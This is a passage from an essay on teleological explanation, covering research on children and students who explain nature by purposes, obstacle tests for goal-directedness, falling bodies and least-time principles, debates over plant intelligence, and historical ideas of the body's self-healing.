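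Neither paradox is a contradiction. A child can know that a tiger is not a chair and still think that somebody made both. A farmer may be an expert on which birds spread which seeds but have no theory of why birds exist. However, the paradoxes show that accepting a purpose is not a sign of general confusion about nature, so there is reason to look for another meaning in the answers.

As an alternative, ojalehto and colleagues propose "relational-deictic" reasoning. "Deictic" describes words such as "here" and "you", whose reference depends on who is speaking. Their main example is a pine tree and a jay in the mountains of California. Asked whether pines grow there because they are homes for birds, someone who thinks only about the pine will say no, because trees grow from seeds, but someone who thinks about both may say yes, since jays nest in pines, eat insects that harm them and scatter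 their seeds. The tree is for nesting from a jay's point of view and for something else from a beetle's, and neither use implies that the tree was designed.

This reading points to a weakness in the usual experiments. In one, children hear about an animal and the rainclouds where it lives, and then choose why there are so many clouds. One answer is that cold and warm air rubbed together in the sky. The other is "to give the animal water to live". Only the second mentions the animal, so a child thinking about how the animal and the clouds are connected has no other answer to choose. ojalehto and colleagues therefore suggest adding physical explanations that describe a relationship, such as that animals and insects pollinate trees and disperse their seeds. If people who now choose purposes switched to these, that would strongly support the relational reading.

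The existing evidence is less direct. When researchers asked preschoolers why birds go up in trees, some children gave a use, such as building a nest, and one said that the birds "love living there". Answers about relationships and the bird's point of view were as common as answers about functions. Studies of Indigenous communities found similar reasoning among people who know nature in detail. Members of the Menominee, a Native American people in Wisconsin, said that porcupines may kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting light reach the ground. The Alzheimer's patients accepted more purposes than healthy people did but were no more likely to mention a creator.

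A comparison with Quechua speakers in Peru fits this pattern, though it fits Kelemen's theory too. In 2016, Ingrid Sánchez Tapia and colleagues asked preschoolers and adults in an Indigenous Quechua-speaking community questions such as why a mountain is tall, and put similar questions to American preschoolers and university students. The Quechua speakers gave purposes for non-living natural things more often than the Americans did, and children gave them more often than adults. The difference between the two groups could come from a culture that pays close attention to relationships in nature, or from schooling, since the American adults were all at university.

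People can know about a relationship without expressing it as a purpose. De Smedt and De Cruz describe how Quechua farmers in Peru and Bolivia look at the Pleiades, a cluster of stars, in June to judge how much rain will come. In El Niño years, high thin clouds make the stars look dim, and the rains are late and sparse, so farmers who see a dim cluster put off planting potatoes for several weeks. They use the stars to forecast rain, but they don't say that the stars are for raining.

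De Smedt and De Cruz also object that ojalehto and colleagues have shown only that the purposes people favour in explanations might be of another kind, not that people don't favour purposes. Some findings are difficult to fit into the relational reading. An unclimbable mountain might be useless to a climber, but that hardly explains why the children in DiYanni and Kelemen's experiment thought it needed fixing.

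In a study of Finns and Americans, which De Smedt and De Cruz also describe, participants looked at photographs of things such as a giraffe, a maple tree and a mountain, and said whether "some being" had purposefully made each one. Finnish atheists said so of natural objects such as mountains 1 per cent of the time when they could answer at leisure, but 23 per cent under time pressure. For religious Finns the figures were 25 and 41 per cent. Hurried people may simply say yes more often, as the Macquarie team found, so the rise isn't proof of a hidden belief. But a question about a maker can't be answered from a jay's point of view, so the relational reading can't account for the answers.

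Jays bury pine seeds and forget some of them, so a pine that attracts jays may leave more young pines nearby. Traffic noise has driven jays out of some Californian forests, and the pines there are doing badly. So "pines grow here because they are homes for birds" may be partly true as an ordinary causal explanation, and it comes close to Larry Wright's formula for functions. A rock that animals scratch themselves on is different, because the scratching doesn't produce more rocks.

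### What agreement with a sentence shows

The sentence "Plants produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" has at least two meanings. It can mean that plants make oxygen for the benefit of animals, which is false, since oxygen is a by-product of how plants make sugar. It can also mean that plants make oxygen and that animals can breathe as a result, which is true. A student who ticks "agree" may have either meaning in mind.

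Coley and Tanner (2015), in *Relations between Intuitive Biological Thinking and Biological Misconceptions*, found that 137 undergraduates often agreed with six mistaken statements about biology. Students who used the language of purpose, essence or human likeness in their written explanations were more likely to accept the matching mistakes. Coley and Tanner concluded that many different misconceptions may grow out of a few habits of thought, and raised the possibility that university biology courses strengthen those habits.

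In their reply, *Challenging Cognitive Construals*, Gouvea and Simon (2018) argued that a habit of thought has to be stable to explain anything. If a student reasons from a fixed belief that nature serves purposes, that belief should appear in different contexts, and researchers who claim it exists should have to show that it does. Gouvea and Simon ran a study to look for this stability, and their results did not fit the idea of fixed frameworks. They think the students interpreted each statement as it came and answered accordingly. The written explanations in the earlier study don't fully meet this objection, because "so that" is as ambiguous when a student writes it as when a researcher does.

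Small changes to a question can change the kind of answer people give. *Processing misconceptions* (2023), a later essay by Gouvea, describes how students may explain what a leaf's color does for the tree if they think the question is *why* leaves change color, but talk about what happens inside the leaf if they think it is *how*. Gouvea also discusses the common mistake that summer comes when the earth is closer to the sun. Many middle-school students dropped this idea as soon as an interviewer reminded them that it can be summer in one place and winter in another, although it looks like a deep-rooted belief because even college graduates say it.

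Children's questions also suggest that they don't assume everything has a purpose. De Smedt and De Cruz report an experiment in which Greif and colleagues showed preschoolers unfamiliar animals, such as a pangolin, and odd objects, such as a "garflom" for flattening towels, and let them ask whatever they liked. The children asked what people used the objects for. They asked what the animals ate and where they lived, but not what the animals were for. De Smedt and De Cruz still think that purpose is a default, but one that people turn to when someone demands an explanation and they have no other.

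Agreement with a single sentence is therefore weak evidence of what somebody believes, though students who agree may still be mistaken. Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, argues that teachers should worry less about the sentence than about the student's reason for accepting it. "Humans have a heart in order to pump blood" is correct if the student has natural selection in mind, but mistaken if the student thinks that a designer, or the body's need for a pump, produced the heart.

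### Atoms that want full shells

Chemistry students provide a harder test of the shorthand view because they use goal words as explanations in a subject where nobody defends the literal meaning. Electrons in an atom occupy shells, and atoms whose outer shell is full, such as neon, hardly react. Sodium has one electron in its outer shell and chlorine is one short of a full one, so students learn to say that sodium "wants" to lose an electron and chlorine "wants" to gain one. Taber and Watts recorded many such remarks in a 1996 paper, which Taber draws on in *Learners' anthropomorphic thinking*. One student said that fluorine was "being greedy trying to grab two electrons". Another said that a hydrogen atom that shares an electron "thinks that it's got two".

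Taber and Watts distinguished weak anthropomorphism, in which the speaker uses goal words as a figure of speech, from strong anthropomorphism, in which the speaker explains events by what the atom desires. A biologist who says that a bacterium is happy in warm broth is using the weak form. So is a student who knows that atoms feel nothing but finds it easier to think of them as people. Taber and Watts considered this a healthy stage on the way to talking about forces and energy. The strong form is a problem because the student looks for no further explanation. According to Taber, students who say that an atom wants a full shell often mean it literally, or have got so used to the phrase that they no longer notice what it implies.

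The claim that atoms react because they want full outer shells is wrong as an explanation. Removing one electron from each atom in a mole of sodium (about 23 grams) takes 496 kilojoules, so a sodium atom by itself doesn't shed its outer electron. A mole of chlorine atoms releases only 349 kilojoules when it takes up those electrons, so the exchange by itself requires a net 147 kilojoules. Salt forms because the charged atoms then attract one another and pack into a crystal, which releases about 787 kilojoules.

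Taber interviewed one student, Jagdish, who was about sixteen and taking advanced chemistry. She said that a sodium atom wanted to form compounds, and agreed with a laugh that it enjoyed forming them. Taber kept asking about stronger feelings to see where she would stop. She didn't think that an atom left out of a reaction would be lonely, but when he asked whether it would be jealous, she said, "It probably does but it can't do anything about it". When he finally asked whether it would hate the other atom, she said that it had no feelings at all.

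Jagdish's answers don't fit neatly into either half of the distinction. She used the atom's wants to explain what it did, which is the strong form, yet she denied that it had feelings as soon as a question made her think about it. Strong anthropomorphism is a fault in an explanation, and a student can commit it without believing that the atom wishes for anything, by not noticing that the explanation is missing something. Varella describes a similar worry about biologists, that people can be so satisfied with a story about what an agent is after that they stop asking how the thing works. Training in chemistry doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Betz and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Talanquer in which even students starting graduate school preferred explanations by purpose to those by mechanism.

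Zohar and Ginossar (1998), in *Anthropomorphic and teleological explanations*, found more encouraging evidence for this view in biology. High-school students who accepted goal-directed or human-like wording did not necessarily reason that way themselves. Reading a textbook full of such wording did not lead students to use more of it in their own explanations, and students said it helped them learn. Zohar and Ginossar had a position to defend, since they were arguing that biology teachers should drop their taboo on this language. Their finding also allows that some students did believe the wording literally.

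### Conclusions that need a real wish

One way to tell whether students mean it literally when they say a stone wants to fall is to see whether they draw further conclusions that only a real wish would support. Anyone who has watched stones fall can predict that the next one will fall, and calling the tendency a wish adds nothing to that prediction. But wanting something normally involves much more than heading in one direction. A creature with a wish may hold back when it would have to give up too much, resent others who get what it wanted, or learn from experience how to get it sooner.

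| What the speaker says | A conclusion that the usual behavior supports | A conclusion that needs a wish |
|---|---|---|
| The stone wants to reach the ground | It will fall if I let go | It will hang back if the fall would break it |
| The plant wants the light | Its shoot will bend towards the window | It will be grateful to whoever opened the curtains |
| The sodium atom wants a full outer shell | It will react with chlorine | It will envy sodium atoms that have already reacted |

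The last column omits reaching the same end by another route, because goal-directed processes can do that without a mind. Expecting a shoot to grow round an obstacle doesn't show that someone believes the plant has wishes.

Jagdish said that an atom might be jealous after Taber had supplied the word. Her answer looks like a conclusion from the last column, but leading questions can produce such answers, as critics of Piaget's interviews pointed out. Her predictions were ordinary chemistry. She said that the jealous atom could do nothing because it was no more reactive than the sodium that had already formed the compound, whereas a more reactive element could have displaced that sodium. She also said that a lone atom would stay as it was until chlorine came near. A chemist who had never used the word "want" would agree with all of this, so her predictions give no sign that she was reasoning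 from what the atom wanted.

The test can miss a belief that a person holds but never uses, and it works badly when a wish and a mechanism lead to the same prediction, as they did in most of this interview. A better question would be one where the two predictions differ. An animal that has found food somewhere goes back there sooner the next time it is hungry. An interviewer could ask about a sodium atom that has reacted with chlorine before and has since got its electron back. If a student expects it to react faster the second time because it now knows what to look for, the student is treating the atom as something with a mind.

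## Whether falling bodies and growing plants have goals

To find out whether a stone or a plant has a goal, someone has to put an obstacle in its way and see what it does next. The psychologist William James explained why in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) by comparing Shakespeare's Romeo with iron filings.

### The obstacle test

Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves just as directly towards Juliet if nothing stops him. If someone puts a card in front of the magnet, the filings stay pressed against the card, but if someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. James wrote that for the filings "the path is fixed", but for the lover "it is the end which is fixed". The obstacle test applies this idea by blocking a thing's usual path to see whether it reaches the same end by another route.

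James also compared air bubbles with a frog. Bubbles rising through water collect under an upturned jar and stay there. A frog that needs air swims down and out under the rim, which at first takes it further from the surface. Moving away from a place in order to reach it is much better evidence of a goal than heading straight for it.

James concluded that pursuing ends and choosing means are the marks of a mind, but such behavior doesn't prove that a mind is present, since a frog without a brain can reach the same end by different means. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of a decapitated frog, and the frog wiped it off with the nearest foot. When he cut off that foot, the frog often used the other one.

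Later philosophers kept the test but no longer required a mind. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel in giving goal-directed things two features: persistence, the tendency to return to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity, the tendency to find that course from different starting points. McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, applied both to animals looking for food, thermostats, torpedoes and growing embryos. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's noise corrects its course when a current pushes it aside, though nobody thinks it has feelings about the ship.

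These criteria are easier to meet than James's test. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and returns after a nudge, so it seems to have persistence and plasticity. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring the correction to be independent of the disturbance. The ball fails this requirement because pushing it up the side produces the force that brings it back. A house with a thermostat meets it, since opening a window cools the room but doesn't by itself light the furnace, so the thermostat has to do that.

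James's test excludes the ball more simply. Suppose a 100-gram ball lies in a hollow 20 centimetres deep near the top of a hill, and the ground outside is 5 metres lower than the bottom of the hollow. Lifting the ball over the rim would take about 0.2 joules, and it would then roll down and end up with 4.9 joules less potential energy than it has now. The ball stays in the hollow because its motion depends only on the slope beneath it, and every slope around it leads back to the bottom.

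The test alone can't show that the ball has no goal, since the ball may fail only because it can't climb. A man in chains can't leave his cell either, but he still wants to, and he walks towards the door once he is freed. We can give the ball the means by rolling it fast enough to cross the rim. It then crosses whether the ground beyond is lower or higher, so the lower ground isn't what makes it cross.

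Even things that pass the test may have goals only in a weak sense. McShea (2023) argues that most long-term trends in evolution are goal-directed to some degree, because larger surroundings keep pushing organisms back onto the same course.

### Stones that fall from different heights

A falling stone fails the obstacle test because it stops on a shelf and makes no attempt to get around it. Thinking of the stone as striving can also lead to false predictions. Aristotle wrote in *On the Heavens* that earth moves faster the nearer it gets to the centre, its natural place. Watching one stone fall seems to confirm this, because the stone does speed up as it nears the ground. The claim also fits the idea that the stone is going home, since a tired horse often speeds up near its stable.

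Comparing two stones dropped from different heights can show whether a stone speeds up because it is close to the ground or because it has been falling for longer, which watching one stone can't. If closeness to the ground sets the speed, both stones should cross the last metre equally fast. But if air resistance is negligible, a stone that has fallen a distance *h* has a speed of √(2*gh*), where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, so the stone dropped from higher up crosses the last metre faster.

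| | Dropped from 5 m | Dropped from 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 m above the ground | 8.9 m/s | 19.3 m/s |
| Speed on landing | 9.9 m/s | 19.8 m/s |
| Time to cross the last metre | 0.107 s | 0.051 s |

The second stone crosses the same metre in about half the time. It also gains less speed there, 0.5 metres per second rather than 1.0, because gravity has less time to act on it. Jean Buridan, a philosopher in fourteenth-century Paris, made the same argument without the numbers. He pointed out that if nearness to the ground caused the speed, a stone from a high place and a stone from a low one would move equally fast a foot above the ground. But as everyone knows, the stone from the high place does more damage.

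Aristotle also thought that heavier bodies fall faster in proportion to their weight, as if they had a stronger inclination to go down. By that rule, a 10-kilogram stone should fall 5 metres in a tenth of the time that a 1-kilogram stone takes. In fact, both take about a second. Gravity pulls ten times as hard on the heavier stone, but that stone is also ten times as hard to accelerate.

A third prediction is that a body trying to reach the centre of the earth would presumably stop when it got there. But a stone dropped down an airless shaft through a uniform earth would be moving fastest at the centre, at nearly 8 kilometres per second, and would carry on to the other side. Similarly, a pendulum moves fastest at its lowest point and comes to rest there only because friction gradually takes away its energy.

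The word "want" leads to a prediction only when people fill in the details from their experience of horses and walkers. None of these mistakes follows from the word alone, since a stone that wanted to reach the ground might just as well slow down to land gently.

### End states that explain without a wish

Physicists sometimes explain an event by the state it leads to. One textbook compares electrons in a wire with a rock that falls "to reduce the gravitational potential energy". Brock and Kampourakis (2022), in *A Justification of Legitimate Teleological Explanations in Physics Education*, defend some explanations of this kind. They object to saying that an atom emits light because an electron wants to lose energy, but accept saying that the light is emitted to conserve momentum, because "to" here refers to a constraint that physical events can't break.

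They propose two conditions: the end state must stand in for the real causes, and the constraint must hold across a wide enough range of circumstances to make the result inevitable. They think a dying star that shrinks "to minimize the total energy" meets both. A gas that expands on heating "in order to keep pressure constant" fails the second, because the pressure stays constant only in some containers. They reject the statement that a balloon "chooses" to be round, but would accept that it is round in order to minimise its surface energy.

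A famous example is the path of light. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat proposed that light takes the quickest route between two points. Suppose a lamp is 1 metre above the surface of a pool and a coin is 1 metre below it, with 2 metres between them horizontally. Light travels about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so the quickest route from the lamp to the coin covers more distance in air than in water.

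- If the light goes straight, it enters the water 1.00 metre along and takes 10.99 nanoseconds.
- If it enters 1.27 metres along, it takes 10.88 nanoseconds.
- If it enters 1.60 metres along, it takes 11.07 nanoseconds.

The actual ray enters at about 1.27 metres and bends there. It looks as if the light had compared the routes before it set off, and Claude Clerselier, a follower of Descartes, complained in 1662 that Fermat's principle was moral, not physical. Wave theory later supplied a physical cause. Light spreads as a wave over all the routes. Routes close to the quickest one take almost the same time, so the waves along them arrive in step and reinforce one another. Elsewhere the times differ more from one route to the next, so the waves mostly cancel.

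In some curved mirrors, light takes a path that is slower than neighbouring paths, which it would not do if it were trying to save time. The wave account also explains this exception, because routes close to a longest path take almost the same time as each other, just as routes close to a shortest path do.

Explanations by least energy need similar care. Brock and Kampourakis say the end state explains the motion well for a ball in a bowl, because the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it starts. But the ball on the hill stays in its hollow, far above the lowest ground, and a ball in a bowl without friction would roll back and forth for ever. Saying that a ball moves "to minimise its energy" is therefore correct only when the ball can lose energy and no rim blocks its way. The same seems true of the star, which has to radiate energy to shrink, so it differs less sharply from the gas than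 they suggest. They admit that how much necessity is enough remains an open question.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett feared that accepting some explanations that cite a goal would mean accepting them all. If we can say that ripples in a pool die down to reduce surface energy, we could also say that they die down to make the surface smooth. Brock and Kampourakis answer that smoothness doesn't stand in for the causes. They also assume that every legitimate explanation of this kind can be restated without mentioning a goal. A physicist can restate the coin example in terms of waves, and the restatement is longer but leaves nothing out.

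### How a shoot bends towards a window

A plant on a windowsill does more than a ball in a bowl. Its shoot bends towards the window, and bends back if someone turns the pot. A young stem bends in these main steps:

1. Light reaches one side of the stem. Proteins called phototropins, which absorb blue light, become more active on that side than on the other.
2. The difference changes the transport of auxin, a growth hormone that moves down from the tip, so that more of it collects on the shaded side, as Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, also describes.
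3. Auxin causes the cells there to pump acid into their walls. The walls loosen, and the water pressure inside stretches the cells.
4. The shaded side grows longer than the lit side, and the stem curves towards the window.
5. Once the tip points at the light, both sides receive about the same amount and grow at about the same rate.

A small difference in growth is enough to bend a stem towards a window. In a stem 2 millimetres thick, 1 extra millimetre of growth on the shaded side turns the tip by about 29 degrees. The stem doesn't need to represent the window to do this. Turning the pot puts the other side in shade, and the same process bends the stem towards the window again. This process is goal-directed in the ordinary sense, and it is also a selected function because bending helped earlier plants to catch light.

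If the shoot were seeking food, red light should attract it too, because chlorophyll absorbs red light well and plants can grow on it. But phototropins hardly absorb red, and most seedlings lit from one side with red light keep growing straight up. Botanists have long relied on this, using dim red lamps to see by during experiments on bending. Some ferns and mosses do turn towards red light, and parts of maize seedlings bend a little. Usually, though, the shoot bends towards blue light, which normally comes from the same direction as the rest of daylight, and does not bend towards red light even though it could use it to grow.

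Plants also respond to misleading signs of their neighbours. Leaves absorb red light but not the slightly longer wavelengths called far-red, so a crowded plant receives relatively more far-red and grows a taller stem. *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors* (Gianoli, 2025) describes experiments in which Carlos Ballaré and colleagues surrounded plants with filters that removed far-red. The plants didn't grow taller stems, although they still had neighbours.

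The experiments show which sign a plant responds to, but they don't show that plants have no goals. When a trout snaps at a metal lure, we don't conclude that it never wanted food. A trout may learn to avoid lures, though, so it matters a great deal whether plants learn.

### Detours in shoots and roots

In 1848, Gustav Fechner, who later founded the experimental study of sensation, described an early obstacle test on a plant. According to Parovel (2026), in *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, a jasmine grew under a table with several holes in it. The stem grew towards the nearest hole. When someone moved the table, the stem changed direction and reached the light through a different hole. Fechner thought plants had an inner life and saw such growth as the expression of a drive.

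The jasmine does better than iron filings would, but each bend could come from the steps above, since light from a new hole would leave a different side of the stem in shade. The jasmine didn't have to grow away from the light first, as James's frog had to swim away from the air. Fechner's other example is weaker. A toothwort that had fallen down a mine grew a stem 20 metres long, instead of the usual 20 or 30 centimetres, and he thought it was persistently trying to reach the light. But toothworts have no chlorophyll and live on tree roots, so light wouldn't have fed it. Many plants also grow long, thin stems in darkness, wherever the light is.

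Roots provide better evidence of detours. A root that meets a stone stops growing down, follows the stone's surface sideways and turns down again at the edge. A falling pebble would stay on top of the stone. Roots can even turn back upwards. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?* (2018), describe an experiment by Li and Zhang with thale cress, a small plant that botanists often study. The seedlings grew in a bottle with ordinary nutrient jelly above and very salty jelly below. Their roots first grew straight down, but curved upwards before they reached the salty layer, at a point where the salt level was only slightly raised.

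The root is not following gravity alone. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo want to call plants cognitive, but they add a caution that applies here. The plant might follow a simple rule in which enough salt overrides gravity, so it would not need to weigh the two.

### Peas that reach for a pole

The strongest recent claims about plant intentions come from Umberto Castiello's laboratory at the University of Padua. Pea plants climb with tendrils, thin threads that curl round whatever they touch. Before a young plant touches a support, its upper part sweeps slowly in loops, a movement Darwin called circumnutation. *Motor cognition in plants* (Bonato, Castiello and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which infrared cameras tracked the tendrils in three dimensions.

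In the first experiment, plants grew near a thin pole, a thick pole, a photograph of a pole, or no pole at all. Plants near a real pole changed the direction of their loops and approached it. Their tendrils moved faster and opened wider for a thin pole than for a thick one. The other plants kept circling until they fell over. In a later experiment with two poles, plants preferred the thin one. They also made more small corrections near a thick pole, as people do when reaching for something that needs care.

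A plant that adjusts its tendrils before touching the pole must be detecting it somehow. The researchers suspected that the roots were detecting it, so they raised some poles above the soil. The plants then failed to find the pole or adjust to its thickness. This also gives a simpler explanation for the result with the photograph, which had nothing underground for a root to detect. Another experiment used poles that were thin below the soil and thick above it. The tendrils approached these as they would a thin pole, although the movement took longer.

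Bonato and colleagues think these movements are "intentional". They make the same claim about pairs of plants. Two peas sharing a pot with one pole moved differently from a pea on its own, and the researchers call this a "social intention". Without a pole, one pea leaned over and the other twined round it, which they interpret as cooperation towards a shared goal.

The evidence supports the claim that plants sense their surroundings, but the further claim that they have intentions depends heavily on definitions. The review defines an action as movement that satisfies an intention, then treats movements that vary with the pole or the neighbour as actions. But a central heating system also behaves differently in a large house and a small one. Roots in a shared pot compete for water and minerals and release chemicals that affect each other, so the paired plants would probably grow differently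 even if neither had any attitude towards the other.

The researchers offer an explanation they call parsimonious. When the surroundings disturb the plant's internal balance, the plant changes its growth until the balance returns. It is only maintaining its own state, though to an observer this looks like complex, well-controlled behaviour. The researchers still call the process cognitive, but it is hard to see what "intention" adds to the explanation.

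### Peas and the fan

Learning would be harder to explain by fixed rules. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that peas could learn by association, as Pavlov's dogs learned to expect food after a sound. Each seedling grew at the bottom of a Y-shaped tube with a fan and a blue light at the top. For three days, the fan blew before the light came on. The fan and light were in the same arm of the Y for some plants and in opposite arms for others.

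The researchers then ran the fan without the light. Roughly two thirds of the trained plants grew into the arm where, given the fan's position, light would have appeared during training. For the second group, this arm was away from the breeze. The fan didn't affect which way untrained plants grew. A fixed reaction to wind can't explain the result, because a breeze doesn't feed a pea and the right response to it depended on each plant's training.

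In 2020 Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants. The people who scored the results didn't know how each plant had been trained, so that their hopes wouldn't affect the scores. He found no sign of learning. Gagliano and colleagues replied that his set-up was unsuitable for testing it. They may be right, since a pea that isn't responding normally to light can't show that it has learned where light will be. But until other laboratories reproduce a finding this surprising, it is weak support for more ambitious claims.

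### The dispute over plant intelligence

Supporters of plant intelligence have other arguments besides Gagliano's peas. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo replied to the philosopher Fred Adams, who had compared plants to a garage door that stops when a sensor detects a car. Adams thought that scientists who say plants "decide" are merely taking the intentional stance, which is harmless if they know it is a metaphor. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo think plants can literally decide, because plants combine information from many sources and prepare for what is coming.

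One of their examples is an experiment by Dener and colleagues, who divided the roots of pea plants between two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and one with a varying supply. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when it held enough to live on, and more in the variable pot when it didn't. Favoring the variable pot then looks like a sensible gamble, since the plant would starve if it relied on the steady one.

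A simple local rule could produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that roots grow by 0, 1, 4, 7 or 8 units when the nutrient level is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The numbers are invented, but responses that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off are common in biology. At a steady level of 1, a root grows by 1 unit, while a root whose supply alternates between 0 and 2 averages 2 units. At a steady level of 3, a root grows by 7 units, while one whose supply alternates between 2 and 4 averages 6. The plant therefore grows more root in the variable pot when nutrients are scarce and more in the steady pot when they are plentiful, although each root responds only to the nutrients around it.

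Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's example of anticipation is a mallow, *Lavatera cretica*, whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise and keep doing so for several days without sun. Adams said this would be cognitive only if the plant represented the future. They reply that he confuses whether plants anticipate with how they do it. This is a good reply if anticipation means only preparing in advance. But an alarm clock does that too, and plants have internal daily clocks, so the mallow doesn't show that any plant expects the sun the way a person does.

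Trewavas (2024), in *Plant intelligence dux*, defines intelligence more broadly, as adaptively variable behaviour during an individual's lifetime. As evidence of memory, he cites priming, in which a plant that has survived an attack or a drought responds faster to the next one. He argues that the plant keeps a record of the event through changes in how it packs its DNA. Plants are intelligent by this definition, but human skin seems to qualify as well, since it tans after exposure to the sun and so protects itself better next time. Gianoli uses tanning to make a similar point about "plant vision", arguing that a response to light isn't enough to show that something sees.

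The best-known critics include the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and the neurobiologist Jon Mallatt. In 2019 Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have consciousness nor need it. They relied on work by Mallatt and Todd Feinberg on the anatomy that consciousness requires, which plants lack. They also said that time-lapse films, which make plants look more like animals, are not evidence of consciousness or intention. The philosopher Chauncey Maher, in *Experiment Rather Than Define* (2020), pointed out that Feinberg and Mallatt had surveyed only animals, so they could discover what features conscious animals share but not whether something without those features could be conscious. In a letter printed beside Maher's, Calvo and Trewavas agreed that time-lapse films can't show consciousness and said they had never claimed otherwise.

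The critics' stronger argument, which doesn't depend on animal anatomy, is that natural selection can build in a useful response whether or not the organism is aware of anything. A response's usefulness alone is therefore no evidence of awareness. People who think plants have minds need evidence of something that a built-in response couldn't do, though the argument doesn't prove that plants lack minds.

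Recent exchanges about plant intelligence have produced little evidence. In a 2024 paper, the historian Sharon Kingsland and Taiz accused supporters of the idea of distorting quotations from Darwin and other eminent scientists to make them sound like allies. Trewavas rejected the whole paper and accused Kingsland and Taiz of ignoring the experimental literature. Calvo and two colleagues accepted that the field needs more evidence but accused the pair of selective reading. In *Understanding otherness*, an editorial introducing the exchange, Nick (2025) asked whether either side had brought new experiments designed to test plant intelligence, and answered "a clear no". He thought the dispute had taught readers very little about plants.

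The disagreement continued in 2026. In February, Parovel wrote that studies of plant movement, including work from Castiello's group, show that plants have some form of intentionality. In September, Rosciglione reviewed much of the same field and concluded that it doesn't support the claim that plants are intelligent, if that means solving problems consciously or deliberately. She accepts that plants have a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition when they combine several signals, choose flexibly between responses and use information from the past. Much of their disagreement is about what to call the behaviour.

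### What would settle it

Everyone in this dispute can accept that plants have goals in the functional sense, because shoots correct their course and natural selection explains why. To show that plants have goals in a stronger sense, researchers would need evidence that a plant's growth depends on some record of what the growth will achieve.

Researchers could start by testing whether plants combine signals. Gianoli complains that researchers often claim "integration" without saying what result would count against it. For salt and gravity, the alternative is that each has its own effect on the root and the stronger one determines how it grows. Researchers could measure each effect separately, predict how the root should grow when both are present, and check whether it grows differently. One study that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo cite reports a difference of this kind in velvetleaf. Plants growing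 alone spread their roots widely regardless of where the nutrients were, but when a competitor shared the pot, the layout of the nutrients affected where their roots grew. Adding two separate reactions together would not explain this result, although a rule with two conditions could still produce it.

A plant version of James's frog would be a harder test. An experimenter could place a shoot near a dim light, with a much brighter light that it could reach only by first growing away from all light. If shoots that had reached the bright light before took the dark route sooner the next time, the bending mechanism alone wouldn't explain the change.

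Psychologists have a more direct test for animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and put some of the rats off the pellets with an injection that made them ill after eating. When the lever came back but no longer delivered pellets, those rats pressed it less than rats that had been made ill at other times. They had never fallen ill after pressing the lever, so they hadn't learned that pressing was bad. They had apparently been pressing to get pellets, which they no longer wanted.

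In a similar experiment with peas, researchers would first train the plants to associate a fan with light. With the fan off, they would then harm one group with strong light and harm a comparison group equally in some other way. Finally, they would run the fan without the light. If both groups still grew towards where the fan predicted light, the response would be a habit. If only the group harmed by light stopped, it would be reasonable to say that the other group was growing there to reach the light, in a sense that doesn't apply to any thermostat. Before anyone can run this experiment, though, independent laboratories have to get peas to respond to the fan at all.

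## Whether bodies try to heal and viruses try to spread

When a person with flu coughs, someone may say that the body is trying to clear its airways, or that the virus is trying to spread. These explanations give the cough opposite aims, but both may be partly right. Coughing removes mucus and germs, which would help explain why natural selection preserved it. It also sprays virus into the room, so a strain that causes more coughing may reach more people. Evidence for one explanation isn't evidence for the other.

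### The healing power of nature

Greek doctors were writing about the body's power to heal itself by about 400 BC. The sixth book of the *Epidemics*, a text attributed to Hippocrates, calls the body's nature the physician of its diseases. It says that nature finds the way without instruction or thought, and its examples include blinking, tears, sneezing and coughing. Later doctors called this the healing power of nature, in Latin *vis medicatrix naturae*. Unlike Aristotle's self-healing doctor, the body in this doctrine needs no medical knowledge. It "cooks" harmful fluids until it can expel them as sweat, pus or urine.

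Galen, a Greek doctor in the Roman empire of the second century AD, held that each part of the body attracts what suits it and expels what doesn't. Nosebleeds sometimes seemed to relieve the sick, so he thought doctors should imitate nature by opening a vein. Doctors still bled patients with fevers in the nineteenth century, when Pierre Louis counted deaths among 77 people with pneumonia in Paris. Of the 41 bled in the first four days, 18 died (44 per cent), compared with 9 of the 36 bled later (25 per cent). The comparison isn't fair, because anyone bled later had already survived the first few days, and Louis had no patients who weren't bled. But his figures didn't support the idea that early bleeding saves lives.

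In 1676 the English physician Thomas Sydenham defined disease as nature's effort "to restore the health of the patient" by getting rid of harmful matter. On this view, the symptoms are the healing process. Most doctors of his time kept smallpox patients under heavy blankets in heated rooms to help drive the matter out through the skin. Sydenham thought the heat made nature's effort too violent, so he gave his patients light bedding and cool air. Both sides believed that the body was trying to expel something, but they couldn't determine from that belief whether to help the effort or restrain it.

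Sydenham, who had gout himself, also thought that gout was nature's way of purifying the blood of old men. But an attack is inflammation around uric acid crystals in a joint, and repeated attacks can destroy the joint. Drugs that keep uric acid low prevent the attacks, which leaves patients better off.

### Homeostasis and fever

In 1926 the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" for the body's ways of keeping its internal conditions nearly steady. His book *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932) refers back to the healing power of nature, but Cannon could describe many of the mechanisms behind it. For instance, when blood sugar rises, the pancreas releases insulin, which moves sugar out of the blood. When blood sugar falls too far, adrenaline and other hormones make the liver release more. Each response depends on how much sugar is in the blood at the time, so no part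 of the body has to know what the sugar is for.

Fever is the same kind of control with a different target, not a breakdown of control. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, normally holds body temperature within a few tenths of a degree of about 37 °C, according to *Temperature control in sepsis*. An infection raises this set point.

1. Immune cells that detect the infection release signalling proteins such as interleukin-6.
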